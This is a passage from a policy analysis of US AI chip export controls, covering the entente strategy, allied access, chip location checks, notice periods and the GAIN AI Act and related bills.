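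Carnegie's proposed replacement would have kept the three groups but added the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group. It would also have raised India's cap, cut the licence-free limit to about 300 H100s, and made clear that the remaining countries could move up. These changes would have answered most of the allies' objections but would not have satisfied Nvidia, which would still have faced caps in much of the world.

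### Amodei's entente

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious exchange in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of other countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its isolated rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

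Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Such offers can go wrong. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

The coalition could share many of AI's benefits without sharing the means to build it. For example, a country can use a drug that AI helped discover without having its own data centre. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei went further and proposed that coalition members freely share chips and chipmaking machines with each other. They would also defend each other with AI and adopt safeguards against using it for repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. The UAE, a monarchy that can already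 buy American chips without a licence, might have trouble meeting them.

Amodei rejects the idea that spreading American technology is mainly a matter of trade policy. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If so, the coalition's lead matters far more than export revenue. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic similarly supports combining tighter chip controls with faster adoption of AI in democracies. The company would profit from both, since it sells AI to democracies and competes with Chinese developers.

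The last step of the plan is the least plausible, because China would have to give up competing and then trust the coalition to keep supplying it. If the coalition stopped, China would have little means of recovering. Beijing was unwilling to rely even on American H200s in 2026, and giving up its own AI would leave it far more dependent. Even close allies have reason to hesitate, since Washington cut every foreign user off from the best models of Amodei's company in the same month that he published his essay.

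In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics. One worry is that a coalition rushing to build powerful AI before China would have less time to make it safe. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects that the strategy divides the world into blocs. Amodei himself says the plan would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance threats and offers.

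### Dividing a fixed supply of chips

To see why a combined policy can treat allies and rivals so differently, suppose the world has 105 units of computing power, of which the coalition holds 90 and China 15.

| What happens | Coalition | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 10 units go to China | 80 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 10 units move from US firms to an ally | 90 | 15 | 6.0 |
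| The ally rents 2 of its 10 units to Chinese firms | 88 | 17 | 5.2 |
| The ally rents all 10 to Chinese firms | 80 | 25 | 3.2 |

Selling ten units to China reduces the coalition's computing power by only 11% but increases China's by 67%, so the ratio of coalition to Chinese computing power falls by nearly half. Sending the same chips to an ally doesn't change the ratio unless Chinese companies use them. If those companies rent every unit, the result is the same as selling the chips to China.

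These invented numbers are fairly realistic, because ChinaTalk's central estimate also puts China's share of the world's computing power at about 14%. On that scale, one unit is about 190,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be roughly three units, and delivering them would cut the ratio from 6 to about 4.8.

The example assumes that the chips work equally well anywhere, but some places lack the electricity to run them. The United States added 55 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and China added 543, according to the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). Suppose ten of the coalition's 90 units are unused in America for lack of power. The ratio of working units is then 80 to 15, or 5.3. Moving those ten units to an ally with spare electricity raises it to 6, and it stays above 5.3 as long as Chinese firms rent fewer than about 1.6 of them. Carnegie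 similarly warned that American companies would have to build more slowly without the power available in Australia, Canada and Norway.

#### Putting American buyers first

In 2025 some senators proposed requiring chip companies to serve American customers before foreign ones. The first draft of their GAIN AI Act would have covered sales to allies as well as to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. MacKenzie, who supports the proposal, also describes a rule for all foreign sales in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*.

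In the illustration, that draft would have blocked the sale of ten units to China if American companies wanted them, which would have kept the ratio from falling to 3.2. It would also have blocked the sale of ten units to an ally, even though that sale leaves the ratio at 6. Blocking the sale to the ally helps American companies compete with allied ones but does not hold China back. During a long shortage, American companies might order every available chip, so a rule that put allies second could leave them with none.

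The Senate passed a version of the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* says this version gave Americans priority only over "countries of concern". The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had described it as a rule about China and other adversaries. But Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes broader duties for any company selling abroad, including a ban on offering foreigners better prices. The narrower rule would have been much easier to reconcile with supplying allies.

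David Sacks, the White House adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration thought it would hinder sales of American AI around the world. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* added that it would restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security. The House version of the defence bill left it out, and in December Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the final version probably would too. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes that members of both chambers had also introduced it as a separate bill.

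By July 2026, lawmakers who wanted to restrict China had three other priorities: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Together they cover chips and the machines that make them. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the defence bill released on 8 December contains all three and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The bill still had to go through a House committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

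### Making access secure and dependable

The US government wants assurance that chips and model weights sent to an ally will not reach China, while the ally wants assurance that it will not suddenly be cut off. Most available measures help with one of these problems, and some make the other worse.

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost | Who has proposed or adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting cloud time | Chips from smuggling | The ally can lose access the same day | IFP and Carnegie; the November rule favours American cloud companies |
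| Chip location checks | Chips from smuggling | Allies must accept hardware that reports where it is | The White House's 2025 plan; the Chip Security Act |
| Data-centre security conditions | Chips and weights from theft and misuse | Expense and delay, especially for small operators | The Diffusion Rule; the Gulf agreements |
| Notice periods | The ally from a sudden cut-off | A real danger continues during the notice | BIS, for some of its published rules |
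| Treaty or law | The ally from a change of policy | Washington loses flexibility | Merchant, for an Australian exemption |
| Models hosted on allied soil | The ally from some foreign interference | Thieves have more places to steal weights | Amazon's European cloud; the Diffusion Rule allowed it for close allies |

#### Keeping track of chips and users

Renting cloud time to an ally keeps the chips in American hands, which is the simplest protection against smuggling but leaves the ally with no backup if the US cuts off access. Location checks would let a foreign company own its chips while making them harder to smuggle. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. One way is to have a trusted computer send the chip a request and time its reply, which contains a code that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre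 at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within four thousandths of a second must be within 400 kilometres of it. That rules out China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could keep the chip from answering, but investigators would then know which chip to look for.

A location check could have shown whether Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, but not who was renting them. Some allies may also fear that a chip that reports its location could later be shut down remotely. Washington could reduce that fear by letting independent experts confirm that the feature cannot disable the chip.

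Security conditions are meant to prevent theft and misuse inside the data centre. They can require guards, background checks, protection against hackers and customer identity checks. A large cloud company can spread the cost over many sites, but compliance may cost a small Brazilian operator more than the business is worth.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends several layers of control because any single one will eventually fail. It suggests limiting the computing power available for training, checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limiting which questions people can ask a finished model and how many. If someone had an independent 50% chance of getting past each layer, they would have a 12.5% chance of getting past all three. In practice, one convincing shell company might get someone past both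 the cloud checks and the limits on a model's users. The third layer also can't restrict the use of open-weight models.

Chatham House says these layers will work only if allies run them together, because a country acting alone leaves gaps at its borders. It also wants like-minded countries to own different parts of the system so that no single country controls everything. Each new layer gives whoever controls it another way to cut users off. If Washington ran all three, it could separately cut off a Japanese company's chips, cloud account or access to a model. Shared control would make this less likely but would also slow the response to a real threat.

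#### Promising that access will last

The length of notice has varied widely. Companies had four months between the Diffusion Rule's publication and its compliance date, the November 2026 rule gave existing data centres with large Chinese customers 90 days, and Anthropic had 90 minutes in June.

A few weeks' warning could help a hospital or bank a great deal by letting it test a replacement before it loses the original. A buyer that stands to lose less will also accept a higher risk of a cut-off. The risk to Washington of giving notice depends on what it is cutting off. Ninety more days of chip sales to an honest Malaysian company would do China little good, but the same delay in cutting off a model that could help attackers might do serious harm. A sensible promise of notice would therefore include an exception for emergencies. To prevent overuse of the exception, the promise could require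 officials to explain the danger to the ally within a few days and let vetted organisations keep their access in the meantime.

A notice period in an ordinary regulation would offer little protection, because the Commerce Department could change the regulation within days. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, but it could still undercut its own promise of reliable supply, as the 1978 Act on nuclear exports did. A treaty would be harder to obtain than a law, since two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, and it would probably contain an exception for national security.

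A law about export licences would not have helped Britain's AI testers in September, because the White House made only an informal request. The law would have to cover such requests too, or developers would have to promise access in contracts that the ally could enforce.

Allies may have to offer something in return for access. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration increasingly judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race, and that shared values are no longer enough. That favours countries with something the American AI industry needs. Others could offer help with security, for example by accepting location checks and helping to investigate smugglers.

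Hosting a model on allied soil keeps data in the country and the service running if a transatlantic cable fails, but it does not stop Washington from ordering an American company to switch the model off. For real independence, the ally would need its own copy of the weights, staff to run the model and legal permission to keep using it. The developer would then depend on the ally's security, and a single theft could not be undone. The Diffusion Rule allowed the most advanced weights to go only to companies based in close allied countries, under strict conditions. That seems a reasonable starting point for a defence ministry or a national cyber agency.

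#### The Atlantic Council's proposal

In its June 2026 report, the Atlantic Council's commission on AI recommended calibrating export controls to constrain rivals without alienating allies or ruining American companies. It also recommended that Washington write a common export framework with its allies, including technical controls that each side could verify. The commission's members included people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

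The commission thought that selling allies an entirely American system would increase their fear of a "kill switch". It proposed "allied AI stacks" that would combine American technology with other countries' strengths in areas where America is weak, such as chip manufacturing, memory and minerals. American companies would have to share some of the business. Allies would also have a better reason to enforce controls on China, because they would be protecting their own industries as well as America's.

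Its advice on dependability was vaguer. It told the government to stress American reliability more than American superiority, plan with allies for emergencies, and give them "better assurances" that their services would continue. A hospital or lender could not rely on those assurances unless they included deadlines and a means of enforcement.

The commission also proposed country groups similar to the Diffusion Rule's. It would distinguish core allies, emerging partners, neutral countries and adversaries, but with clear standards for moving up and more care not to exclude existing allies. Such a system could support a fair exchange with a country like Malaysia, which might accept location checks and inspections of its data centres' customers. In return, Washington could promise to decide licence applications within 30 days, give 90 days' notice of new restrictions, and move the country up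 a group after two years without a serious leak. BIS would need many more licensing staff to meet the 30-day deadline, and Congress would have to write the notice period into law for it to outlast the officials who promised it.
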